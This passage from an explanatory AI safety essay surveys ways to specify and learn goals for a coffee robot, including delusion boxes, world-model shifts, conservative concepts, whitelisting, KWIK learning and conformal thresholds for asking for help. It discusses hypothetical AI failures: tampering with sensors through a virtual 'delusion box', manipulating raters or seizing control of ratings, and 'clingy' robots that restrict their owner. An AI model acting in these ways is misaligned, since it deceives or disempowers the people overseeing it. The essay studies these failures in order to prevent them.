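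*U*(*s*) = −‖*φ*(*s*) − *φ*(*G*)‖.

Utility is highest, at zero, when the two summaries match. If *φ* records only the current camera image and weight, the fake sandwich also gets zero, so the formula alone does not rule it out. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing *φ* so that the system can easily predict from it what it would observe after any action it might take. If the system moves the camera to one side, a real sandwich still looks like a sandwich, but the fake one is visibly a picture on a sheet of paper. A summary that was the same for both would give the wrong prediction for one of them, so *φ* has to distinguish them.

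Suppose the summary has two numbers, where the first is 1 if the object looks like a sandwich from the front and the second is 1 if it looks like one from the side. The goal state and any other real sandwich are both (1, 1), so a real sandwich has a utility of 0. The fake is (1, 0), with a utility of −1. Similarly, a coffee robot could learn to distinguish coffee from a brown coaster, because only coffee would pour out if the robot tipped the cup.

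The method breaks down if the system can control everything it will ever observe, because predictions can distinguish real from fake only when some action would reveal the difference. Suppose the system unplugs the camera and the scale and connects its inputs to a virtual reality it has programmed, which researchers call a *delusion box*. If it tries to move the camera, the program shows it the side of a simulated sandwich, and if it tries to lift the sandwich, the program reports the right weight. Every prediction that is correct for a real sandwich is also correct here, so the summary can again be (1, 1) and the utility 0, although there is nothing to eat.

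Taylor and colleagues admit that fetching a sandwich is probably easier than programming a virtual world. They think a system is more likely to choose the virtual world when its real task is very hard.

They suggest that the system's past might help. Just before it enters the virtual reality, the system could still look at the real, empty table, so the summary of that moment should be far from that of a real sandwich. Suppose the distance is 10, and the designers allow *φ* to change by at most 1 from one moment to the next. Then the summary just after entry must be at least 9 away from that of a real sandwich, so the virtual sandwich gets a low utility.

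But the summary must also be able to change from "no sandwich" to "sandwich" when lunch really arrives, which takes ten moments at this rate. A system might enter its virtual world just as gradually, perhaps by replacing one sensor at a time. Taylor and colleagues suggest exploring the idea and say it still needs formal work and experiments.

### When the world model changes

A goal defined in terms of a system's world model can fail if that model changes. Soares illustrates this with a system whose only goal is to produce diamond. The programmers think of matter as made of atoms, and of diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. They label the training examples by counting such atoms. They also write a tool that finds the carbon atoms in the world model, so the system can count them in any future it evaluates.

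The system then learns more physics and adopts a model in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in this model, so every plan appears to produce zero diamond, even plans that would fill a warehouse with it. The system's predictions have improved, but its goal no longer refers to anything in its main theory of the world.

The system might not stop at this point. Suppose it still gives a probability of one in a million to the old theory, in which atoms are basic. Every plan has a value of zero under the new theory, but under the old one, plan A would produce 10 units of diamond and plan B would produce 5 million. The expected values are 0.00001 and 5, so the system chooses plan B because of a theory it considers almost certainly false. In reality, plan B might produce no diamond and do a lot of harm.

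A person can easily see that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by carbon. The system needs a way to make this connection itself, and to make it again whenever its model changes. Soares suggests that it could keep the original sensor data and use each new model to work out again what the labels referred to. He considers this promising but says it needs new ideas. He suspects that the system would need a world model with several levels, because people describe most of their goals in terms of things like cups rather than particles.

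An ordinary software update could cause a milder version of this in the coffee robot. Suppose one network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, and the robot's classifier reads that list. If engineers replace the network with a better one, the third number, which used to rise as the cup filled, may now vary with the lighting. Engineers can fix this by running the flagged recordings through the new network and retraining the classifier on its output.

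That repair is possible because the flags are attached to recordings, which don't change when the robot's model does. But a goal that depends only on what recordings look like is easy to satisfy with fakes. A goal that refers to the robot's world model may distinguish real coffee from a picture of it, but that goal must still work after the model changes.

### Concepts learned from human language

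Most of these arguments predate large language models. One could reply that a model trained on human writing already has concepts of coffee, vases and diamonds, so the flags only have to indicate which of those concepts the person has in mind. Soares anticipated part of this reply in 2015, when he wrote that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the data to infer that they care more about whether happy-looking things have brains than about the breeze nearby.

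The reply is strongest against missing variation. A language model's preferences among the rules that fit the flags resemble people's preferences. Its training text includes many descriptions of broken vases and almost always treats the breakage as unwelcome, so the model can favour the rule that nothing else should break even though no flag supports it. It can also list features that the person who made the recordings forgot. The vision-language models that judge robot attempts without task-specific flags already rely on such knowledge.

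Language training should also make it easier to change the world model. A model trained on chemistry textbooks can connect six protons with carbon, so programmers no longer have to write that translation by hand. But this helps only if the robot's goal uses the connection. If the reward comes from a small classifier that takes internal numbers as input, the language model's knowledge of chemistry makes no difference.

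Even when the agent has the right concepts, the same flags can fit several of them. "A full cup of coffee", "a cup that the owner would accept" and "a cup that looks full to the person flagging" are all ordinary ideas, and they agree on almost every recording. If that person once mistook a coaster for coffee, the third fits her flags better than the one she intended.

A system can also understand a goal without pursuing it. Soares points out that people know why natural selection made sex pleasurable and still use contraceptives. Early goals survived later training in Brown and Young's mazes, which gives some reason to hope that concepts learned from human writing would too. But those agents kept their first goal whether or not anyone still wanted it, and their networks were tiny and had learned no language. Whether a robot built on a language model pursues what its owner means by coffee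 depends on the training that turns the model into a policy. That training can be under-specified in the same way as in CoinRun.

Concepts also can't make up for information the sensors don't provide. GPT-5.5 certainly has the concept of a closed tap, but it often misjudged whether a robot had closed one when Liu and colleagues showed it only the current image.

Finally, people don't all use a concept the same way. A laboratory-grown diamond is as good as any other for a drill, but some people wouldn't accept one in an engagement ring. A system can learn from human writing that people disagree about this, but it still has to find out what the person it is working for wants.

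## Keeping close to approved examples and noticing ambiguity

When several goals fit every flag, the robot can act on the most cautious one or ask its owner which she meant. Acting cautiously means accepting only states that closely resemble the approved examples, so neither a coaster on a cup nor a full cup beside a smashed vase counts as success. A category that a machine keeps this narrow is called a *conservative concept*. To ask at the right moments, the robot has to keep track of the goals that still fit and recognise when a state satisfies some of them but not others.

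### Between the simplest rule and the tightest

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains the idea with numbers. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are otherwise unlike the examples. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" fits too, but it includes nothing new. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple as the first rule and includes far fewer numbers.

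Suppose people show a machine five burritos and five other objects, then ask it to make a sixth burrito. None of the examples contains botulinum toxin, so the simplest rule that separates the burritos from the other objects may well accept a burrito that does. If people flagged a botulinum-laced burrito as bad, the machine might still accept one laced with ricin, and after that was flagged, one with radioactive iodine. A rule that accepts as little as possible would exclude all three poisons, even if nobody had thought of them, because the five good burritos contained none. Taken to the extreme, though, such a rule accepts only the exact arrangements of molecules in those five burritos, and the machine can't make a sixth that satisfies it.

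Taylor and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a machine that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 scanned screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule for telling them apart may accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The tightest rule accepts only the scanned screwdrivers, and the machine can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan. Training the machine to produce objects that a second program can't distinguish from the examples has a similar drawback, because the second program might detect differences too fine for the machine to control, for instance if the machine doesn't have the exact shades of paint.

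In the discussion below the Arbital entry, a reader asks whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that avoids wrong approvals. One could train such a classifier by counting each wrong approval 100 times as heavily as a wrong rejection. This would help if the flagged examples included bad burritos close to the good ones. But if none of the examples is poisonous, training never penalizes a rule for accepting poisonous burritos, however heavily wrong approvals count.

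A poisonous burrito can also look exactly like a safe one. Arbital therefore proposes that the machine stay close to the objects that caused its observations, not just to the images. This brings back the problem with real and fake sandwiches.

Plans can also be conservative, by using familiar methods. A machine that makes burritos by buying ingredients and cooking them is less likely to poison anyone than one that assembles them with nanomachines. If the best plan contains an unusual step, the machine can show that step to a person before taking it. But familiar methods can still be harmful. A machine that has to make people smile might restrict itself to real human faces and existing drugs, and still give everybody heroin. Arbital presents conservatism as one safeguard among several, and warns that a powerful enough search may find a dangerous case even within a narrow concept.

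### Penalising the size of a category

In 2018 the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a way to train for narrowness directly. In *Open-Category Classification*, the classifier can label an input "unknown", and it pays a penalty for every part of the input space that it doesn't label this way. For an input *x* with the correct label *y*, the total loss is

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *λ*₁*R*(*θ*) + *λ*₂*V̂*(*f*).

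The first term measures the error of the classifier *f* on the flagged example. The second measures how complicated the classifier's weights *θ* are. The third grows with *V*, the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known category. *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

Arbital's numbers show how the terms pull against each other. Suppose the only possible inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the four rules below have complexities of 1, 3, 5 and 12. All of them fit the examples, so the first term is zero. With *λ*₁ = 1 and *V̂* equal to the share of numbers accepted, the total losses are:

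| Rule | Share accepted | *λ*₂ = 0 | *λ*₂ = 20 | *λ*₂ = 200 | *λ*₂ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50% | 1 | 11 | 101 | 501 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9% | 3 | 4.8 | 21 | 93 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7% | 5 | 6.4 | 19 | 75 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4% | 12 | 12.8 | 20 | 52 |

Each setting of *λ*₂ selects a different rule, from the widest at 0 to the bare list at 1,000. The examples don't determine which setting to use, so somebody has to choose it.

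New flags can widen the category again. A classifier trained on white cups might reject a single approved blue mug, because expanding the category to include it would add more to the loss than the error does. After enough approved blue mugs, the errors add more to the loss than the extra space would, and the category expands to include them. A reader of the post pointed out that the penalties for errors and space have to be added, not multiplied. If they were multiplied, a classifier could bring its loss to zero by labeling everything unknown.

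The share of the input space is easy to calculate for numbers up to 99 but not for pictures. There are 256¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, far too many for any program to check. Random sampling doesn't help much either, because nearly every random image looks like static. A narrow coffee classifier and one that is much too broad might both reject the entire sample.

For a decision tree, which labels an input through a series of simple tests, a program can calculate exactly what share of possible inputs the tree accepts. If the only test is whether a pixel's brightness lies between 100 and 149 on a scale of 256 levels, the share is 50/256, or about 20%. Neural networks have no such simple formula. For them, Turner favours compressing each image into a short list of numbers and searching that smaller space for the outer edge of the category. The program could ignore the middle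 because almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface when the space has many dimensions. With 50 dimensions, 99.5% lies in the outer tenth of the radius. But the number of points to check still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Turner reports no experiment, and suggests starting with input spaces small enough to count completely.

### Allowing only approved changes

A robot can also be conservative about what it changes. Turner (posting as TurnTrout) proposed *whitelisting* in *Worrying about the Vase*. The robot learns a list of permitted changes from videos of acceptable behaviour and is penalised for any other change. The coffee recordings show empty cups becoming full and beans becoming grounds, but never a vase becoming shards, so the robot is penalised for breaking a vase even though nobody has flagged a broken one.

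To apply the list, the robot divides the scene into objects and gives each a probability of belonging to each class. Suppose it is 95% sure that an object is a vase before it swings its arm and 5% sure afterward, with the rest of the probability now on "shards". The penalty is proportional to the 0.90 of probability that moved from "vase" to "shards". The list specifies the direction of each change, so permission to turn shards into a vase wouldn't include permission to break a vase.

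Turner compared an ordinary learning agent with a whitelisting one in 100 random grid worlds. Both earned reward for reaching a goal quickly, and neither had an explicit penalty for breaking things. With reasonable amounts of simulated sensor noise, the whitelisting agent finished every level without a side effect, while the ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. But the object classes in these worlds were given in advance. In a kitchen, the robot would have to decide whether permission to fill white cups extends to blue mugs, the same problem as in the burrito example. A version without fixed classes compares each change with the nearest approved one and sets the penalty by the distance between them.

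Whitelisting can miss changes that leave an object in the same class. If the robot spills salt into the sugar bowl, the bowl is still classed as a sugar bowl. Turner's own example is passing a strong magnet over a hard drive. The robot may also prevent people from making changes, which Turner calls clinginess. If its owner starts to cut up an old shirt for rags, the robot could reduce its penalty by taking the scissors away, or by locking up everything in the kitchen that might change. Penalizing the robot only for changes that wouldn't have happened without it might help, but requires it to predict what would happen if it did nothing.

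TurnTrout also suggests letting the agent propose additions to the list. If one forbidden change blocks many otherwise good plans, the agent can ask whether to permit it.

### Could a learner find the safe concept by itself?

In the discussion on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) questioned whether a machine needs a special preference for narrow concepts. He suggested that it consider many possible meanings of "burrito", give each a probability, and make the item most likely to be a burrito. Suppose the coffee robot gives a probability of 50% to "a full cup", 30% to "a full cup of hot coffee" and 20% to "a full cup of hot coffee, of normal size". A bucket-sized cup of cold coffee fits only the first meaning, so it has a 50% chance of being right. A full, normal-sized cup of hot coffee fits all three, so it has a 100% chance, and the robot makes it without being told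 to be conservative.

Yudkowsky answered that the most probable burrito might still be a strange one. If the bad examples are stale burritos, the machine may make something as unlike a stale burrito as possible, unless one of its candidate meanings sets a limit on freshness. It might also make an object whose appearance manipulates people into feeling certain it is a burrito. In the coffee example, a cup of boiling coffee also gets a probability of 1, because none of the three meanings sets an upper limit on temperature. Yudkowsky accepted that a large enough collection of meanings might produce conservatism, but thought aiming for narrowness directly could be easier to engineer.

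Three days later Christiano made a stronger objection. He had little hope that a machine would extend a concept from examples in the intended way. But suppose people can build a process that judges whether something is a burrito, and they reward the machine for satisfying it. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the machine will get the most reward by learning it and keeping to things that fit it, so nobody has to program caution separately.

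Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build the judge, because it would have to recognise poisons unknown to its builders and prevent the machine from seizing control of the ratings. Christiano replied that, more likely than not, the judge would need to be only modestly more powerful than the machine. If it checks 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times the machine's resources on each and still increase total resource use by only 50%. He called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

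So they disagreed mainly about how reliable the judge is. If the judge is reliable, ordinary training may be enough to make the agent cautious. But the coffee robot's judge is its owner, who looks at camera images. She can reject a bucket of coffee but might approve a cup with detergent in it, so the robot still has reason to make coffee similar to the cups she has drunk before.

### Asking when the rules disagree

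Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept might consist of the cases that are unambiguously good. A case is an *inductive ambiguity* if rules that fit all the training data give different answers for it. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes KWIK, a way of learning that gives an answer only when all such rules give the same one.

Suppose the coffee robot starts with four rules. Rule A accepts any full cup, and rule B any full white cup. Rule C accepts a full cup if nothing in the kitchen is broken, and rule D makes the same demand but also insists on white. The recordings show only white cups and unbroken kitchens, so all four rules fit. Before acting, the robot predicts the state its plan will lead to and applies every rule to it:

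| Predicted state | A | B | C | D | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full white cup, vase intact | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Proceeds |
| Empty blue mug, vase intact | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Drops the plan |
| Full white cup, vase smashed | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject | Asks |
| Full blue mug, vase intact | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject | Asks |

One morning the shortest route to the counter leads through the vase. Rules A and B accept the predicted result and C and D reject it, so the robot stops and shows it to its owner. She flags it as undesired, and the robot deletes A and B. A few days later all the white cups are dirty. C accepts the blue mug and D rejects it, so the robot asks again. She says the mug is fine, and the robot deletes D. It stops asking because only C is left.

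Each question rules out at least one rule, because the rules on one side of the disagreement must be wrong. Starting with |*H*| rules, the robot therefore asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions, three here, and never mislabels a state. It would have needed all three if the owner had wanted D and the robot had first seen a blue mug next to a smashed vase, because her answer would then have ruled out only A.

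This guarantee holds whatever states the robot meets, even if an adversary chooses them. Li and colleagues do not assume that examples come independently from one fixed source, although *Open-Category Classification* describes KWIK as making that assumption. This matters for a robot because its actions influence what it meets next.

### What the guarantee requires

This method works only if one of the rules is correct. Suppose the owner also refuses cold coffee, which none of the four rules mentions. All of them accept a full white cup that has been standing for two hours, so the robot serves it without asking. Its questions can't reveal the problem either, because it asks only when some rules accept a state and others reject it, so at least one rule remains whichever answer she gives. The robot will learn that its rules are inadequate only if she complains without being asked.

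MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes it as unrealistic to expect the true rule to be in the set, because the machine has to store its rules and the universe is more complicated than any of them. The talk presents early work on a weaker condition, which requires only that the machine's beliefs give every possible labelling at least 1/*k* of the probability that the unknown correct beliefs would give it. Initial results suggested that a learner that met this condition could avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases.

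The robot also needs reliable answers. If the owner is inconsistent, the robot can learn only the probability that she would accept a given state. Estimating that probability to within *ε*, with a chance of failure of at most *δ*, takes (1/(2*ε*²)) ln(2/*δ*) answers, by a standard formula in Li and colleagues. For *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the robot needs 185 independent answers about the same scene.

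Finally, the rules must be simple or few, because some quite ordinary sets of rules can require a very large number of questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider rules that each accept exactly one state. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 states, and a robot that meets the right one last will have asked about all the others. For rules that list required features, such as "full and upright", Li and colleagues show that the number of questions may grow in proportion to 2^(*n*/2) for *n* features, which for 40 features is about a million. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2016 that efficient methods existed only for simple kinds of rules, such as small finite sets, and left open how to extend the guarantees to neural networks. Comparing a few trained networks, as Reddy and colleagues did with their four classifiers, detects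 some ambiguities but offers no such guarantee, because all the networks may have learned the same wrong rule.

Allowing a single mistake greatly reduces the number of questions. Sayedi and colleagues let the learner follow the majority of rules when only a few disagree, and ask when the minority is large. If the majority is wrong, the learner makes its one mistake, but only the small minority of rules remains. The maximum number of questions falls from |*H*| − 1 to about √(2|*H*|), or from 4,999 to about 100 with 5,000 rules. Accepting one mistake in exchange for fewer questions makes sense when the mistake would be minor, such as giving black coffee to someone who takes milk, but not when it could start a fire.

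### Choosing the question

The bounds are so large partly because a KWIK learner can't choose which states it sees. If the robot can also ask about imagined states, it can choose questions that distinguish between the possible rules quickly. For each of 40 features, it could imagine a state that lacks only that feature and ask whether the state is acceptable. It would then learn which features the owner requires in 40 questions instead of perhaps a million.

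The usual measure of a question is its *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer will reduce uncertainty on average:

gain = *H*(*b*) − Σ *P*(*a*) *H*(*b* | *a*), summing over the possible answers *a*.

Here *b* stands for the robot's beliefs about which rule is right, *b* | *a* for its beliefs after answer *a*, and *H* for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely rules have an entropy of 2 bits. Asking about the full white cup beside a smashed vase leaves two rules whatever the answer, which reduces the entropy to 1 bit, a gain of 1 bit. Asking about a full blue mug beside a smashed vase has a one in four chance of identifying rule A and otherwise leaves three rules, for an average gain of 0.81 bits. The robot should therefore ask about the white cup first.

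Information gain doesn't measure whether the answer matters. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. If the wind was the same in every training example and no example included a happy-looking thing without a brain, the questions about wind and brains might each divide the remaining rules in half and so yield one bit.

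Questions with a high information gain can also be meaningless to the person answering them. *Reliable prediction* (2016) notes that a learner that asks about the most ambiguous cases may ask "weird" questions. One remedy is to draw questions only from a realistic model of what could come up. This would remove images that don't resemble anything, but not the questions about wind, because wind is realistic.

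A better measure is how much the answer would improve the robot's decision. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses this measure to choose questions. Suppose a vase blocks the only route to the counter. Making coffee is worth 10, and breaking the vase loses 50 if the owner cares about it, which the robot thinks has a 50% chance of being true. Pushing through has an expected value of 10 − 25 = −15, so without asking, the robot gives up and gets 0. If it asks, half the time it will learn that it may push through and get 10, so the question is worth 5 on average, before subtracting anything for interrupting her. Asking whether she minds a breeze is worth nothing, because the robot would do the same thing after either answer. Maximising information gain is a special case of this method in which the robot is rewarded for being certain instead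 of for making coffee.

The calculation gives the right priorities only if the robot already suspects that a vase could be worth 50. If the robot had never considered that possibility, it would also value the question about the vase at zero.

### Questions from language models

Language models could supply such suspicions from their training text, but knowing what people care about doesn't guarantee good questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) cites experiments in which language models chose poor questions in games of twenty questions, and other work in which they lost track of what they had learned. A model that forgets an answer may later act on a rule which that answer refuted, and which a KWIK learner would have permanently deleted.

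Its remedy is to train the language model on questions chosen by a Bayesian agent, a program that calculates which question has the highest expected information gain. The calculation takes a lot of compute, but developers need to run it only once, during training. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) also uses information gain as the objective, but trains a model to ask open-ended questions in ordinary language. Both methods should help a model narrow down possibilities more efficiently. Neither objective scores the question about brains higher than the one about wind if the two divide the possibilities equally well. The game of twenty questions can't test whether a model favors the brains question either, since every correct guess counts the same.

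The 2026 study of rational clarification comes closer to a test of relevance, because it scores a question by how much the answer helps with the task. Part of its evaluation uses 2,000 ambiguous queries, each with a list of the conditions under which different answers would be right. A simulated user reveals some of this information when the model asks. The methods that asked questions scored above the study's baseline and below its upper reference point. This supports the idea that a model can ask for information it needs, though the simulated user had a prepared list of relevant conditions, and the owner of a coffee robot has no such list.

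*StreamDuo* (2026), a system that comments on video games it has never seen, uses human commentary to learn which questions are worth asking. During training, a frozen copy of the model estimates how likely a human commentator's next line is, first without the answer to a possible question and then with it. The logarithm of the ratio measures how much the answer helps. If knowing a monster's name raises the probability of the line from 0.02 to 0.30, the gain is 2.7, and the system learns to ask at that point. If the model already recognises the hero, the probability might rise only from 0.50 to 0.52, a gain of 0.04, and the system learns not to ask.

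A coffee robot could learn in a similar way from the comments that people attach to their flags. It would then seldom ask about the wind, because hardly anyone mentions it. But people also leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, including the subject of Soares's question about brains, so a robot trained only on their comments might never ask that question.

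## Setting the threshold for asking

Even a robot that asks good questions needs a well-chosen threshold for when to ask for help. It would eventually break something if it never asked, but asking about every cup would make it useless.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

Suppose going ahead with a plan would do harm *L* with probability *p*, and asking costs *c* in time and annoyance. If the robot goes ahead, its expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, and the supervisor stops every harmful plan, it loses only *c*. It should therefore ask when *pL* is greater than *c*, or

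*p* > *c*/*L*.

If a broken vase is 200 times as bad as an interruption, the robot should ask whenever the chance of breaking the vase is above 1/200, or 0.5%. It should therefore ask even when it is 99% sure that its plan is harmless. If the possible harm is a fire that is 20,000 times as bad as an interruption, the threshold falls to 0.005%.

The rule has a long history in pattern recognition. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, credits a 1970 paper by Chow with proving that a classifier should decline to answer when the probability of its best answer is below a set level. The same reasoning gives a second threshold when dropping a harmless plan is also a mistake. Suppose that mistake has a penalty of 10, because the owner gets no coffee. Dropping the plan is then better than asking only if 10(1 − *p*) is less than 1, the penalty for asking, which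 means *p* is above 90%. The robot should go ahead when *p* is below 0.5%, ask when it is between 0.5% and 90%, and drop the plan when it is above 90%.

A fallible supervisor raises the help threshold, because a question prevents less harm. If she wrongly approves a fraction *q* of harmful plans, asking costs *c* + *pqL* on average, and the threshold becomes

*p* > *c*/[*L*(1 − *q*)].

If the supervisor misses one harmful plan in five, the threshold for asking rises from 0.5% to 0.625%, and if she misses half of them it rises to 1%. False alarms raise it further. If she misses one in five and also forbids 5% of harmless plans, with a loss of 10 each time, the threshold is about 0.93%. A robot with an inattentive supervisor should therefore ask less often, even though it is less safe. Past some point it would be better to improve the supervision, or to have the robot stop if stopping does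 little harm.

The calculation also depends on how much a single question covers. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 0.1% risk of breaking the vase. A robot that compares each step's risk with the 0.5% threshold will never ask, but the whole plan has a risk of about 1%. Asking once about the whole plan would carry a penalty of 1 and avoid an expected penalty of about 2.

### How many safe outcomes it takes

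The rule requires an estimate of *p*, and showing that a risk is small takes many attempts. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is below *p*, the robot needs enough harm-free attempts to bring this chance down to 5%. For small *p*, that takes about 3/*p* attempts, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the risk is below 0.5% therefore takes about 3/0.005 = 600 harm-free attempts.

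So the robot needs about 600 safe outcomes before it can stop asking about a type of plan. If one vase breaks during that time, the number rises to about 950. The threshold for a fire is 0.005%, so the robot would need 60,000 outcomes without a fire.

These outcomes must also be independent and resemble the plan in question. Six hundred cups of coffee made on an empty counter provide no information about the risk of reaching past a vase, and six hundred passes by the same vase in the same position provide little about the risk with a taller one. In practice the robot has to pool outcomes from situations it considers similar, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well it judges similarity.

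### Thresholds from labelled examples

Most robots have a score from a neural network instead of a trustworthy probability. *Conformal prediction* turns such scores into a threshold with a known error rate. A person collects a calibration set of scenes that played no part in training and marks the right option in each. Suppose the coffee robot has nine such scenes, and its model gave the right option these probabilities:

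0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.15.

For each scene, the program subtracts the probability the model gave the right option from 1 to get a score. It sorts the *N* scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, where *ε* is the tolerated failure rate. With nine scenes and *ε* = 0.2, this is the eighth score, 0.60. In every new scene, the robot keeps each option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. If exactly one option is left, the robot goes ahead with it. Otherwise, it asks.

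For example, if "use the white cup" gets 0.75 and "use the blue mug" gets 0.20, the robot takes the white cup. If they get 0.48 and 0.45, it asks.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new scene comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are put in order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the robot keeps the right option. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model leaves the robot with more options, so it asks more often.

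Very low failure rates still require a lot of data. For *ε* = 0.5%, the robot needs at least 199 calibration scenes. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time.

The guarantee also covers only the average failure rate, whereas the *c*/*L* rule applies to each plan. A robot could keep its overall failure rate at 0.5% while taking a 50% risk of failure in one scene out of every hundred. The risk in those scenes would be 100 times the *c*/*L* threshold, so the robot should ask.

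### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, the best-known use of this method in robotics, which was built on language models of that time. Someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model proposes four next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probabilities it gives to the five answer letters are the scores.

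The researchers used 400 calibration scenes, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions and four hours for sequences. They also made the guarantee stricter. The basic guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets they could have collected, so an unlucky set could give a threshold that is too lenient. Being 99% sure of an 85% success rate with their particular set requires calibrating for a failure rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

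They tested the robot in an office kitchen with a target of 85%. The comparison method added options, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities reached a chosen total. The researchers tuned that total so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often:

| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% |
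| Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for plans, but it had to ask for help in two-thirds of the scenes. Some of these questions were unavoidable because many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The robot also failed to carry out some of the right plans. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the fourth and fifth answer letters. When it replaced the original language model, the plans still met the target, but KnowNo asked for help in 86% of the scenes.

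For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated whole sequences, because what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next. They scored each sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step. With a target of 75%, a robot sorting toy food chose the right plan in 76% of trials. It asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials.

Dietterich is less enthusiastic about using conformal prediction to decide when to decline. In an unpublished test on handwritten digits, his conformal classifier declined 72% of cases, and its sets contained the right digit 99.97% of the time. A classifier with a simple cut-off on the highest probability, which he chose using labelled examples, declined 33% of cases and was right 99.87% of the time. The conformal classifier had a lower error rate, and some of the additional declined cases may have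 been needed to achieve it. In KnowNo's kitchen, the comparison method treated the model's probabilities as accurate, whereas Dietterich's cut-off came from labelled data. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having labelled examples, whichever formula turns them into a threshold.

Language-model agents now use similar thresholds. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that decline to answer, call a search tool or ask a clarifying question when their uncertainty is high. It describes fixed thresholds as simple but brittle. Agents that learn in training when to use a tool take more resources to develop but adapt better to a particular field. Other systems carry uncertainty forward from each step to the next, so that several small doubts can together trigger a question.

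### When the scenes change

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee under distribution shift, because new scenes don't come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Suppose somebody calibrates the coffee robot for a 5% failure rate in a house where 1% of scenes contain a vase. The robot leaves out the right option in 60% of the scenes with a vase and in 4.4% of the others, which averages 5%. It then moves to a house where half the scenes contain a vase. With the same threshold, it fails in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 4.4%, or about 32%, of scenes.

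The robot won't necessarily ask more often in the new house. If its model assigns high confidence to the route through the vase, only that option passes the threshold, and the robot takes it without asking. Someone who knew about the vases could give more weight to the calibration scenes that contain one. But a set of 400 scenes from the first house would include only about four such scenes, and none if that house had no vases.

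The supervisor's preferences can change too. Ren and colleagues assume that people always answer faithfully, and in the sorting task they simulated a person with fixed preferences. If the coffee robot's owner switches to decaf, the calibration set still reflects her old preference.

### Assuming the worst

Theorists have looked for rules that protect an agent even in situations unlike any in its data. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst plausible model of the world. The agent starts with the model it considers most probable and adds others in decreasing order of probability until their combined probability exceeds a number *β*. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

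Suppose the coffee robot gives a probability of 70% to a model in which breaking the vase doesn't matter, and 25% to one in which breaking it ends all future reward. Going through the vase is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0 in the second, while going round is worth 0.6 in both. With *β* = 0.6, the robot considers only the first model and goes through the vase. With *β* = 0.9, it considers both models, and because the worst case for going through is 0, it goes round.

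A purely pessimistic agent would learn little, because it avoids trying anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it hand over any decision to a supervisor, called a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the supervisor at random, in proportion to its beliefs. It then calculates how much reward the supervisor would get in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent asks. It also always asks if its worst-case value is zero. Suppose the worst-case value is 0.6, the supervisor would get 0.8, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. There is then a 10% chance that the margin is below the 0.2 difference and the agent asks.

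The agent provably does at least as well as the supervisor eventually, and its probability of asking approaches zero. It can also do better than the supervisor. In one example, the supervisor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

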